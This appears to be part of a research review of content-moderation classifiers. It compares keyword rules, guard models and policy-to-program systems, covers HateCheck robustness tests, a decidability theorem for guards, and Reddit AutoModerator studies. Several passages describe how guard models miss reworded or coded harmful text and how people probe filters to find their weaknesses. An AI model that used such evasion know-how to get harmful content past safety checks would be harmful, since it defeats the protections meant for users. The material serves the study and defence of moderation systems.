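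|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 44 (22.0%) | 5 (2.0%) | 12.3 |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0 (0.0%) | 83 (33.2%) | 14.8 |
| Model as judge | 12 (6.0%) | 13 (5.2%) | 33.4 |
| PL-Guard | 1 (0.5%) | 36 (14.4%) | 30.4 |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers and caused 23 more needless refusals. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common harmful requests are. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful and these rates held, PL-Guard would prevent five or six more harmful answers and refuse about 900 more harmless requests. Both systems would refuse fewer harmless requests in practice, since XSTest's safe prompts are meant to look dangerous.

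The experiment does not show that logic rules are better at telling safe from unsafe. Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard at only one threshold, and a judge with stricter instructions might also have refused more and complied less. The size of the difference also depends on the evaluator. When measured by a simple check for phrases such as "I'm sorry", the rate of harmful help was 38.5% for the judge and 0% for PL-Guard, and the rate of needless refusals was 15.2% for the judge and 34.0% for PL-Guard.

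All these figures describe the answers after the chatbot's model has rewritten them. A rewritten answer could be bad even if PL-Guard diagnosed the draft correctly, or good even if PL-Guard misdiagnosed it. The percentages are therefore not comparable with the F1 scores of guard models on XSTest, which measure classification.

The researchers also varied the level of detail in the policy.

| Predicates | Harmful help | Needless refusals | Seconds per prompt |
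|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 16.4% | 25.9 |
| 8 | 1.5% | 16.0% | 25.7 |
| 16 | 0.5% | 14.4% | 30.4 |
| 24 | 0.5% | 14.4% | 32.5 |

The version with 16 predicates gave three fewer harmful answers and five fewer refusals than the version with four, a difference that could easily be chance. Even the version with four gave fewer harmful answers than the judge. On this benchmark, a policy that anyone can read in a minute provided most of the benefit.

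In PL-Guard's design, a language model translates a written policy into predicates and rules. For the experiment, however, people wrote the policies with help from GPT-5.5 and checked them by hand, so the results do not show whether a model can do the translation alone.

A reviewer can use the probabilities to work out why a failure happened. In one case, a user asked for another person's official record, and the chatbot gave procedural advice. The predicates for a harmful request and a harmful answer had probabilities of 0.060 and 0.107, so the rule's probability was 0.006 and PL-Guard did not change the draft. The rule had worked as written, but no predicate covered private records about other people. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding one, but they also note that the final answer was arguably safe despite the benchmark's label, because it directed the user to the proper government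 office.

### Turning policies into programs

Checklists and simple logic rules have trouble with policies that involve counting or that apply differently to different parts of a text. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses ordinary Python code to combine the predicates instead. The following invented program enforces a ban on insulting other users three times in one discussion.

```python
def violates(thread, author):
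    insults = 0
    for message in messages_by(thread, author):
        if ask("Does this message insult another user?", message):
            if not ask("Is the writer only quoting someone?", message):
                insults += 1
    return insults >= 3
```

The function `ask` sends a question to a small language model, and ordinary code does the counting. The program checks for quotation only when it has found an insult, which saves requests. Zhang and colleagues found earlier that guard models do badly when they have to combine many rules and exceptions, which this program doesn't require the model to do.

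In SCOPE, strong language models write the program. They start with a single predicate that contains the whole policy and improve the program in rounds. After each round, one model examines the errors. It works out which answers would have to change for the program to reach the right verdict, and uses this to decide whether to reword a question or change the code. Other models then write new test cases where the program is likely to depart from the policy, and a strong model labels them. Each proposed change must be based on a clause of the policy, not just on a phrase in one of the examples.

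Methods such as CLIPPER learn only from the labelled examples they receive, so they may miss an exception in the policy if no example involves it. SCOPE's generated cases can expose the omission. But SCOPE then treats the strong model's labels as the correct reading of the policy, so that model's misreadings can end up in the program.

Mazza and Levi report that their method had the highest average accuracy of those they compared, and that its verdicts hardly changed between runs, whereas those of reasoning models often reversed. Their four tasks concern the conduct of chatbots and AI agents, such as finding violations in long records of an agent's actions, and each has between 163 and 371 examples. None involves hate speech or harmful prompts. They also found that programs for weaker models contain more predicates, because the questions have to be simpler. A platform that uses a weaker model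 to save money may therefore have a longer program to read.

*Scalable, Context-Aware NLP Moderation for Child Safety*, by Fillies, Mitsikas and colleagues, applies the same approach to law. Their 2025 prototype is a chat room that adapts to each user's location. When someone from a new country or state posts a message, one language model lists the relevant laws and another turns them into facts for a logic engine. Each fact contains one or two kinds of content, a place and a legal source. For example, one fact lists extremist symbols combined with a symbolic threat as illegal in California and cites the state's penal code. A third model labels each message from a fixed list of harms, and the engine looks for facts that match those labels.

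This needs only one labelling request per message, but the model must choose from dozens of labels at once. The facts are easy to read but can be wrong. One cites "18 U.S.C. §2244A" as the US law against sexual harassment. Title 18 does not appear to have a section with that number, and section 2244 concerns abusive sexual contact, not messages. A lawyer could find this error in minutes, but the facts go straight into the engine in the process that Fillies and colleagues describe.

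Real policies also contain relations between rules that a list of separate facts leaves out. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating images with text, represents a policy as a network of small rules. One rule can override another, as an exception does, or change the threshold at which another applies. This structure lets researchers test whether a model has misunderstood a single rule or how rules combine.

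Language models also write rules for AI agents that use software tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) lists GuardAgent, where a model generates the guardrail's code, and AgentGuardian, where a model generates control policies. Some agent rules need no predicates about meaning. For example, code can check whether an agent asked for confirmation before it made a payment, because the system records both steps in a fixed format. Few rules about posts and comments can be checked this way.

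### The price of flexible predicates

A language model can answer questions about a text even if nobody anticipated the text's wording, and operators can add a predicate by writing a sentence. However, the model has to run on every item they classify. Girón and colleagues measured the following times for answering all ten questions on a single graphics card. The last column shows the out-of-domain AUC with a tree trained on Measuring Hate Speech.

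| Model answering the questions | Seconds per text | Time for a million texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.19 | 2.2 days | 0.854 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.24 | 14 days | 0.897 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.70 | 31 days | 0.870 |

RuleChef's rules would take about ten minutes to process a million passages from its own task. The checklist could use less compute than it does now. Gemma 3 4B was about 14 times as fast as Gemma 3 27B and lost less than 2 points of AUC. The published system also runs all ten questions on every text, although the path traced above used only six. Running them in the tree's order would skip the unneeded questions, but the model would have to answer the others one after another.

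Single-token answers need even less computation. In PL-Guard, going from 4 to 24 predicates added under 7 seconds per prompt, about a third of a second per added predicate. Most of the 30 seconds went to other steps, including writing and rewriting the answer. The concept bottleneck model also reads only one token per adjective and reuses part of the computation between prompts, but it needs about 240 queries for each text.

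Errors in the answers can also add up. If each answer were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, all six answers on a path would be right only 74% of the time. Not every wrong answer changes the verdict, and a reviewer can see which answer to question. But the reviewer can't see how the model reached that answer, and the short justifications in xList-Hate may not give the real reason for it.

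The choice of model also affects performance more than a reader could tell from the questions and rules. With the same ten questions and trees fitted to HateXplain, out-of-domain AUC ranged from 0.569 with Llama 3 1B to 0.901 with Mistral 24B. On a dataset of replies to internet trolls, logistic regression with the same adjectives had a macro F1 of 0.356 when Llama 2 scored them and 0.671 when Llama 3.1 did. An operator who replaces the model therefore has to test the whole system again, even if every question and rule stays the same.

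## Rewording, coded language and quotation: robustness tests and limits in theory

A keyword program only compares characters, so it misclassifies text whenever the characters don't reflect the meaning. Suppose a service bans threats of physical harm and enforces this with two rules.

```
flag if the text contains "hurt you"
flag if the text contains "beat you up"
```

The table applies them to six sentences. In the last one, "florp" stands for a word that users have recently coined for hitting someone.

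| Kind of sentence | Text | Threat? | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit threat | I'm going to hurt you. | Yes | Flags |
| Reworded threat | You'll be leaving here in an ambulance. | Yes | Misses |
| Misspelling | I'm going to hrut you. | Yes | Misses |
| News report | The court heard that he wrote, "I'll hurt you." | No | Flags |
| Condemnation | Saying "I'll beat you up" is never funny. | No | Flags |
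| New term | I'm going to florp you. | Yes | Misses |

The program classifies one sentence correctly and five incorrectly. It catches one of the four threats, a recall of 25%, and one of its three flags is correct, a precision of 33%. Adding a rule can fix any one of these errors, but most such fixes cause new errors.

| Added rule | Errors repaired | New error |
|---|---|---|
| Flag "ambulance" | Reworded threat | Flags "The ambulance is on its way" |
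| Flag "going to", then any word, then "you" | Misspelling, new term | Flags "I'm going to call you" |
| Flag "florp" | New term | Few, until the word gets a second meaning |
| Allow any text with quotation marks | News report, condemnation | Allows a real threat that also quotes something |

With the second and fourth additions, the program makes only one error on the six sentences. It would do much worse on real messages, because people write "I'm going to call you" and "I'm going to miss you" far more often than they threaten anyone. A reader can foresee this kind of error from the rule but needs those messages to find out how often it happens.

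### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) does something similar for hate speech, with 3,728 test sentences. It uses functional tests, a method from software engineering in which each test checks one ability of a program. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. From a list of 59 abilities, they kept 29 that they could test with short English sentences whose correct label was beyond dispute.

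Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble them. "I love immigrants", for example, is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". Most sentences come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups, such as women or Muslims, so researchers can also change only the group. If a classifier gets one version right and the other wrong, the cause must be the part that changed.

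The researchers tested two versions of BERT, a neural text model, and two commercial services, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the share of sentences that three of these systems classified correctly. Reclaimed slurs are slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves.

| Test | BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with a slur | 60.4% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
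| Reclaimed slurs, harmless | 39.5% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Swearing, harmless | 99.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Negated hate, harmless | 12.8% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Replies that quote hate to condemn it | 26.6% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Hate with digits in place of letters | 48.0% | 68.2% | 16.2% |
| All hateful sentences | 75.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |

SiftNinja did well on some harmless sentences only because it flagged so little. BERT and Perspective made the same errors on quotations as the keyword program, and they flagged most sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die". Both handled swearing almost perfectly, so they had not simply learned that rude words are always hateful. But they had apparently almost learned that slurs always are, perhaps because their training data contained plenty of harmless swearing and few reclaimed slurs.

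Early language models did no better on quotation. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama 3 misclassified 94% of the replies that quote hate to condemn it, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. Llama 3's error was only 6% when digits replaced letters, so a model can recognise disguised words and still misjudge a writer's purpose in quoting hate.

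By September 2026, most of these errors had disappeared. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current models, including DeepSeek Flash and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful sentences and on harmless ones, ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%. MiniMax still misclassified 27 of the 173 replies that quote hate, sometimes even though its explanation identified the text as a quotation. HateCheck has been public for years, so the models may have seen its sentences in training, and part of the improvement may not carry over to new text.

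All four models misclassified the same 26 sentences, 24 of which abused an individual or a group without legal protection, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels such sentences harmless because they do not target a protected group. Many platforms would remove them, so these errors reflect HateCheck's narrow definition of harm more than a weakness in the models.

### A word list and guard models on the same sentences

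The general-purpose models in that test are larger than most guard models. None of these studies included a plain word list, but Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compared a list of offensive words called HurtLex with a neural toxicity classifier and three guard models on the same HateCheck sentences.

They used only the difficult parts of HateCheck. The hateful sentences were all implicit, with no slurs, swearing or direct insults, and the harmless ones contained things like group names, quoted hate and reclaimed slurs. The table gives the results for English. The word list answers only yes or no, so its entry in the last column is balanced accuracy, which equals AUC for such a classifier.

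| System | Harmless flagged | Implicit hate missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

The word list did worse than chance because it flagged harmless sentences more often than hateful ones. When the researchers restored very common words they had removed, the list missed fewer hateful sentences (45.7%) but flagged more harmless ones (70.2%), as the "ambulance" rule would. The toxicity classifier, although a neural network, was hardly better than chance.

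The guard models were much better at telling the two groups apart, but they made the same kinds of mistake. PolyGuard flagged even more harmless sentences than the word list did. Its AUC was high, so a stricter threshold would help, but no threshold would make the word list work well. Human annotators reached a balanced accuracy of 0.99 on the same sentences, well above even the best guard model.

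This comparison puts both the word list and the guard models at a disadvantage. Leaving out explicit hate removes the sentences on which a word list does best, and HurtLex was developed from an Italian list by partly automatic translation, so a list written for one platform's policy might do better. The guard models were built to screen requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy, which HateCheck does not represent. Sabadin and Harding work for a company that builds safety systems based on behaviour, the approach they favour in the paper.

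The gap between guard models and word lists can disappear in other languages. On Hindi written in Latin letters, the word list flagged nothing because its entries are in the native script. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 77% of the implicit hate in this text, and all three guard models had an AUC of 0.54. Their AUC in Arabic was between 0.55 and 0.59. In both cases, a guard model costs far more than a word list and is little better at distinguishing hateful text from other text.

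### Group names and dialects

Classifiers often treat a group's name as a sign of hate because the name appears in so many hateful training examples. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that five commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon frequently relied on terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies opposing hate, and missed too much hate that did not name its target.

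*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared word lists, trained classifiers and guard models on 308,308 sentences from the web. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappa between a list of sexual words and the guard models was 0.25 for Llama Guard 3 and about 0.50 for Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge. Sexual text usually contains sexual words, so a careful human reader would partly agree with the list too. The agreement therefore does not prove that the guard models rely on those words.

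Among sentences that at least one of the older filters had flagged, Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% of those mentioning transgender people and 22% of those mentioning cisgender people. The figures for women and men were 30% and 19%. The word list of sexual terms showed the same pattern, but a list of slurs was biased by omission, flagging fewer sentences about transgender people because it contained none of the relevant vocabulary.

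Raw differences like these reflect both the group's name and whatever else the sentences contain. To separate the two, Wang and Song used HateCheck's templates to compare each group's error rate with the average for the other six groups on sentences that were identical except for the group named. Across all harmless sentences, the model GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the matched sentences, its error rate for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points above the average for the other groups. Most of the original errors were on sentences containing reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

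Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash did so 4.4 points more often. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the sentence about women but caught it for another group, and in 22 of these its explanations differed to match. For example, it described disgust at "women like you" as personal dislike and disgust at "trans people like you" as an attack on a group.

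Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. Hy4's gap for women shrank only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. Its gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because the definition mentions national origin but not immigration status. A rule that draws its group names from a single list would treat all seven groups alike if the list included them all, and a reader could check the list in seconds.

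Dialect is harder to check. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets labelled tweets in African American English offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. The study's annotators marked fewer of these tweets as offensive after learning the likely dialect, so part of the bias was already in the labels. Ghimire (2025) found in *How AI Fails* that toxic-bert, a widely used neural classifier, still gave African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of standard American English.

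Rules learned from biased labels inherit the bias. If annotators often marked posts containing a certain dialect word as violations, CLIPPER would accept a rule that matches the word, because its acceptance test depends only on how the labels are distributed. A reader who speaks the dialect could spot the word and delete the rule, but could not do this with an association spread across a neural network. The language model that writes the rules may not detect the problem, however. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which toxicity filters had removed so much African American Language from training text that it made up at most 0.18% of documents in major datasets.

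### Guard models on reworded text

In the six-sentence example, rewording the threat changed the verdict. Guard models should be less sensitive to wording, since they process the whole text. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested this with a small language model that paraphrased chatbot responses and discarded any paraphrase whose meaning had changed. They counted how often a guard model labelled at least one paraphrase differently from the original.

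| Guard model | Original clearly unsafe | Original ambiguous | Original clearly safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8 billion | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.6% |

"Clearly" here means that the model gave the original a probability of being safe below 25% or above 75%. Responses that the models had confidently labelled unsafe were far less stable than those they had labelled safe. A response counts as changed if even one of its several paraphrases changes the verdict, so the figures do not mean that half of all paraphrases do. The same small model both wrote and checked the paraphrases, so some may have been milder than the original.

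Training can reduce the problem. For each set of *n* paraphrases with safety scores *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, Pinneri and Louizos chose a common target *t* and trained the model to reduce the average distance from it,

(|*p*₁ − *t*| + … + |*p*ₙ − *t*|) / *n*.

Using the mean score as the target made the models consistent partly by pushing every score towards "safe", and their accuracy fell. A more cautious target, which depends on whether a few paraphrases have unusually high or low scores, avoided this. It reduced Llama Guard 3's average rate of changed labels from 44.5% to 24.7% and raised its accuracy on a separate benchmark from 72.5% to 74.5%. On unfamiliar styles such as legal language, Llama Guard 3 became more stable on clearly unsafe responses, but its rate of changed labels on clearly safe ones rose from 6.5% to 10.0%.

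Less direct wording can also have a large effect. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of harmful requests when they were worded bluntly and 15% of the same requests when they were worded indirectly.

Another experiment found much smaller effects, but on an easier task. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) studied guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. They reworded the user's request in six ways and left the action unchanged. To measure random variation, they also changed only the request's spacing. For every general-purpose model, rewording changed the verdict at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the spacing change did. For four guards built for this task, the difference was 1.3 to 3.5 points on average, and 2.9 to 7.7 points for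 translated requests.

That experiment reworded only the context, whereas a moderation system has to handle rewording of the text it judges. The most stable model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request entirely, so its stability doesn't show how well it understands paraphrases.

None of these three experiments included a keyword program, but its behaviour is easy to predict. Its verdict stays the same as long as the matching phrase remains in the text, whatever else changes, and it misses the text once the last matching phrase is gone. A guard model may detect the threat in the sentence about the ambulance, but nobody can tell in advance which harmless rewording will change its verdict. The earlier results on linear models suggest that, for deliberately disguised text, having disguised examples in the training data matters at least as much as the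 type of classifier.

### New terms and ageing word lists

HateCheck cannot test the sixth sentence, which contains the new term. Röttger and colleagues note that their sentences are fixed and so do not measure how classifiers cope with changes in language. Some of these changes are ordinary slang, and others, known as algospeak, are responses to moderation. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes algospeak as language adapted to avoid automatic detection while remaining clear to a broad audience. These aims conflict, since readers will not understand a term that hides its meaning too well. That limits how far such language can drift, and it gives a language model that understands the context some chance of working out the meaning.

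A word list cannot catch a new coded term until someone adds it. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a cycle in which platforms ban particular terms and users replace them. Communities also give new meanings to previously harmless words, images and sounds. If a platform bans one of these, it starts flagging people who use it in the old sense, so a list can lose precision as well as recall over time. Guard models also become outdated, because their training data have a cutoff date. An operator can explain a new term in the policy given to a model like gpt-oss-safeguard, just as a moderator can add a line to a rule set.

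A language model can write a new rule very quickly, as RuleChef's repairs showed. But the repaired rules applied to court decisions, whose language changes slowly, and a person had told the model what was wrong with each rule, so the repairs do not show that a model could keep a rule set up to date as slang changes.

Finding the new term probably takes much longer than writing a rule for it. The program gives no sign that it has missed a post, so the platform has to find the term in some other way, such as through user complaints or random checks. If one post in 1,000 contains the term and reviewers read 200 random posts a day, they will see it once every five days on average, and they may need several examples to be sure of its meaning. A platform could speed this up by running a guard model on a larger sample and passing the posts that the rules missed to the model that writes the rules.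 But the guard model would have to recognise the term, and its mistakes could end up in the rules.

A new rule also needs testing on recent harmless posts. Otherwise a language model could keep the rule set current by adding ever broader patterns, which would wrongly flag more harmless posts, as happened when Sabadin and colleagues enlarged their word list. Old test sets cannot reveal this problem because they contain few harmless uses of newly popular words.

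### What the decidability results prove

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) answer a precise version of the question of whether better engineering could eventually remove all such errors. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts, and a guard as any program that always finishes with a verdict of "block" or "pass". A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output of a language model and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if some program can determine, for every text, whether the policy forbids it.

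Their main theorem assumes that the language model can output any finite text. Under this assumption, an exact guard is possible if and only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts, and a guard that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

The proof is short. If a policy is decidable, the program that decides it can serve as the guard. Conversely, an exact guard gives the right verdict on every text the model can output. By assumption, the model can output any text, so the guard decides the policy. A guard for an undecidable policy must also be wrong on infinitely many texts. If it were wrong on only finitely many, a programmer could in principle add a list of those exceptions, and the corrected program would decide the policy.

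A ban on particular phrases is decidable, meaning that a program can apply it correctly to every text. The two-rule program at the start of this section enforces the policy "no text may contain 'hurt you' or 'beat you up'" exactly, and makes its five errors only when the policy is about threats. Policies about what a text does can be undecidable. An example is a ban on computer programs that delete a user's files. Someone could write a program that runs a calculation and deletes the files only if the calculation ends. To classify every such program correctly, a guard would have to work out whether any given calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

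The theorem applies to both guard models and rule sets, because a language model running on a computer is also a program. Randomness does not help, since for an undecidable policy every randomised guard is wrong at least half the time on some text. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one kind of classifier to the other.

The theorem also tells us little about ordinary moderation. If a platform limits the length of posts, the number of possible posts is finite, and a table listing the correct verdict for each would be an exact guard. The table would be impossibly large, and no general method can produce it for an undecidable policy, but the theorem does not rule it out. The proof applies only to policies that have a definite answer for every text. "No threats" becomes such a policy only after someone has settled all the unclear cases, and whether the policy is then decidable depends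 on how they settled them.

The theorem also does not set a minimum error rate. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, and any error rate above zero, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs less often than that rate. A low average error is less reassuring when people deliberately search for mistakes. If a share *α* of uses is hostile, a share *σ* of those succeeds, and each success does at least *λ* of damage, the expected damage per use is at least *ασλ*. With one hostile use in 1,000, a success rate of one half and damage of 200 per success, the expected damage is 0.1 per use, however low the guard's error rate is for everyone else.

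### Whether to publish the rules

People looking for a classifier's mistakes could read its published rules to see which phrases it matches, and test a message on their own computer before posting it. This is a serious objection to readable rules, because a keyword program has no other defence once the matching phrase is removed.

The usual reply is that people can also find the weaknesses of a filter they cannot read. Hartmann and colleagues did this for research, using only the verdicts of the five commercial services. They sent more than five million queries and identified the words the services relied on. Two of the services were free, and Microsoft charged $0.40 per 1,000 queries, so sending five million queries to its service would have cost about $2,000. Algospeak also shows that ordinary users can learn what a hidden filter blocks by watching which posts disappear.

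Secrecy gives some protection, though incomplete, because probing takes time and a service can limit the number of queries or suspend accounts that send suspicious ones. With a published list, an attacker can succeed on the first attempt, so the service sees no failed ones. The difference is smaller for guard models that anyone can download, such as Llama Guard, because an attacker can test any number of messages in private, even though the model's logic is unreadable.

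A rule set can also be readable without being public. A platform can show all the rules to its moderators and outside auditors, but tell users only which policy item their post broke. It could also publish the rules that are hard to evade, such as a ban on a fraudster's payment address, and withhold lists of words that are easy to replace.

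## People who write and maintain moderation rules: field studies and a user experiment

Reddit has depended on readable rules for more than a decade. Volunteer moderators run its communities, called subreddits, and many use AutoModerator, a keyword program that removes or approves posts according to rules the moderators write. AutoModerator is much better evidence of what happens to readable rules once a community relies on them every day than of how well a language model would write them, because people write its rules.

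### How AutoModerator works

A Reddit user, Chad Birch, wrote the program to help moderate r/gaming, and Reddit adopted it for the whole site in 2015, according to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019). Each community has its own rules. An invented rule against threats could look like this:

```
type: comment
body (includes): ["hurt you", "beat you up"]
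~body (includes): ["in the game"]
action: remove
action_reason: "Possible threat: {{match}}"
```

The program removes any comment that contains one of the phrases in the second line, unless it also contains the phrase in the third line ("~" means "not"). The last line records the matching phrase in the moderators' log. Moderators can use regular expressions instead of plain phrases, and a rule can approve content as well as remove it.

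About 22% of Reddit submissions between March and October 2018, or 17.4 million posts, were removed, so volunteer moderators need some automation. Robert Peck, who moderates the picture forums r/pics and r/aww, told MIT Technology Review that he would be lost without AutoModerator, even though it cannot analyse images. It checks post titles and finds spam accounts by looking for parentheses, which their automated posts often use. *Creating Group Rules with AI* (2026) cites research on subreddits that changed their rules to require image captions so that AutoModerator would have text to check.

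### Errors and upkeep

For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 other moderators, including some from r/politics and r/space. Jhaver described the same problem with quotation that HateCheck exposes. If a community bans an obscene word, AutoModerator also flags posts about a politician's use of that word, and the people who posted them have to ask a moderator to restore them.

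Moderators tend to fix a rule only after it has caused trouble. *ModSandbox* (2022) draws on a survey of AutoModerator users and interviews with five of them. It presents a tool that runs a new rule on a community's existing posts and flags likely false alarms and misses before the rule takes effect. The 2023 version notes that moderators still spend a lot of time checking that their rules work as intended.

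Moderators update phrase lists far more often than the policies those lists enforce. *Creating Group Rules with AI* cites earlier research that found moderators constantly adding new phrases and web domains. By contrast, *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) tracked the written rules of many subreddits for seven and a half months and found that moderators edited fewer than 0.93% of the rules per week. At that rate, the average rule would change less than once in two years.

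When a policy does change, a keyword program can take a lot of work to update. In one of the recorded edits, r/antiwork replaced "No politicians, no CEOs" with a rule against politicians, employers, landlords and police. A guard model that takes the policy as input needs only the new sentence, but someone maintaining a keyword program has to work out which phrases identify a landlord.

Few moderators may be able to do that work. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues note in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) that only people who know regular expressions and programming syntax can use all of AutoModerator's features. Horne, a journalist, writes in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) that some rules may be years old and written by someone who left the community long ago. So a rule set can be readable in principle even if nobody on the current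 team understands it.

A language model could help here by translating a moderator's request into AutoModerator's format, much as RuleChef's model rewrote rules after a sentence of criticism. The closest documented case is in *Creating Group Rules with AI*, which studied WhatsApp group administrators who wrote rules with Meta's chatbot. Those rules were written in ordinary language for members to read, not for a program to run.

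Automation also doesn't necessarily reduce moderators' work. *Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation* (2025) found that volunteer moderators on Reddit did 20.9% more policing, particularly of subjective rules, after their communities adopted bots. In larger communities, they also gave users more explanations and suggestions. Volunteers stayed longer as well, which may mean that many preferred this work to the routine removals that bots had taken over. The study covers moderation bots in general, not only keyword programs.

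### Removals that people reverse

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) uses five years of public moderation logs from 24 subreddits, with 4.3 million approvals and removals. Bots, including AutoModerator, took 44% of these actions. About one action in seven belonged to a disputed case, in which at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on the same item.

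In 87% of disputes, a bot acted first and a human last, and in 93% of these the human approved the content directly after the bot removed it. The first decision in a dispute was a removal 95% of the time when a bot made it and an approval 69% of the time when a human did.

The 87% is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that only 46% of the actions in disputed cases belong to cases involving a bot. Both figures can be right only if disputes among humans had about 14 times as many actions per case as disputes involving bots, which seems unlikely. Bots clearly play a large part in disputes, but their exact share is uncertain.

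These percentages leave out removals that nobody disputed, so they don't mean that AutoModerator is wrong nine times out of ten. Bots took about 1.9 million actions in total. The disputed cases involving bots contain about 267,000 actions, and each case needs at least two, so there were at most about 133,000 such cases, or seven for every 100 bot actions.

Even this figure may understate the error rate, because moderators may never have looked at many of the wrong removals, or overstate it, because some reversals may not have corrected a mistake. The logs contain signs of such reversals. For example, one community's bot announced that it was filtering all comments by default, so a human who then approved an ordinary comment would appear to be overruling the bot.

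Other reversals clearly corrected keyword errors. AutoModerator removed a comment from a "fellow europoor" about body fat because "europoor" was on a list of racist terms. It removed another for containing "entrenched", because a rule meant to ban discussion of transgender topics matched the letters "tren". Matching whole words would have prevented the second error but not the first.

In the political communities, AutoModerator also removed comments such as "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot", and moderators rarely reversed these removals. Alipour and colleagues attribute this to differences in moderation culture. A rule doesn't necessarily work well just because moderators don't complain about it.

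The reasons given in the logs fit the earlier results on spam and reviews. Formatting, links and spam caused few disputes. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which users of one community descend on another to disrupt it, also made up larger shares of the disputed cases. However, only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments had a usable reason.

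Human moderators also disagreed with one another. In 11,587 cases where two moderators made opposite decisions, the second had been in the role an average of 51 days longer than the first. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting beginners, but senior moderators may also have the authority to overrule others.

### Language models on the disputed cases

If keyword rules cause so many reversals, a language model might do better on the same comments. Alipour and colleagues gave six models a comment and its community's name, description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. The sample had 24,000 cases, half of them disputed, with equal numbers of approvals and removals. They treated the last action in the log as correct. The table shows the macro F1 of Llama 70B, the best of the six models. Random guessing would score about 0.50.

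| Type of case | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | 0.61 |
| Disputed, with a bot | 0.59 |
| Disputed, humans only | about 0.51 |
| Undisputed, with a bot | about 0.51 |

The model was hardly better than guessing when people disagreed with one another. It did somewhat better when a bot was involved in the dispute, which suggests that many of the bots' mistakes are visible in the text. The low score in the last row is probably due to missing information rather than a failure to understand the comments. Bots also remove content because an account is new or has a low reputation score, and humans often put a whole discussion under review, but the model had no information about the account or the discussion.

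A second test gave similar results. The researchers trained a text model to predict each decision and measured how much the text helped it:

PVI = log₂ *p*(correct decision, given the text) − log₂ *p*(correct decision, without the text).

In a balanced sample, the second probability is ½. If the model gives the correct decision a probability of 0.8 after reading the comment, the pointwise V-information (PVI) is about 0.68. If that probability is 0.3, the PVI is about −0.74, so the text made the model's prediction worse. PVI was lower for disputes among humans than for undisputed human decisions, and higher for disputes with a bot.

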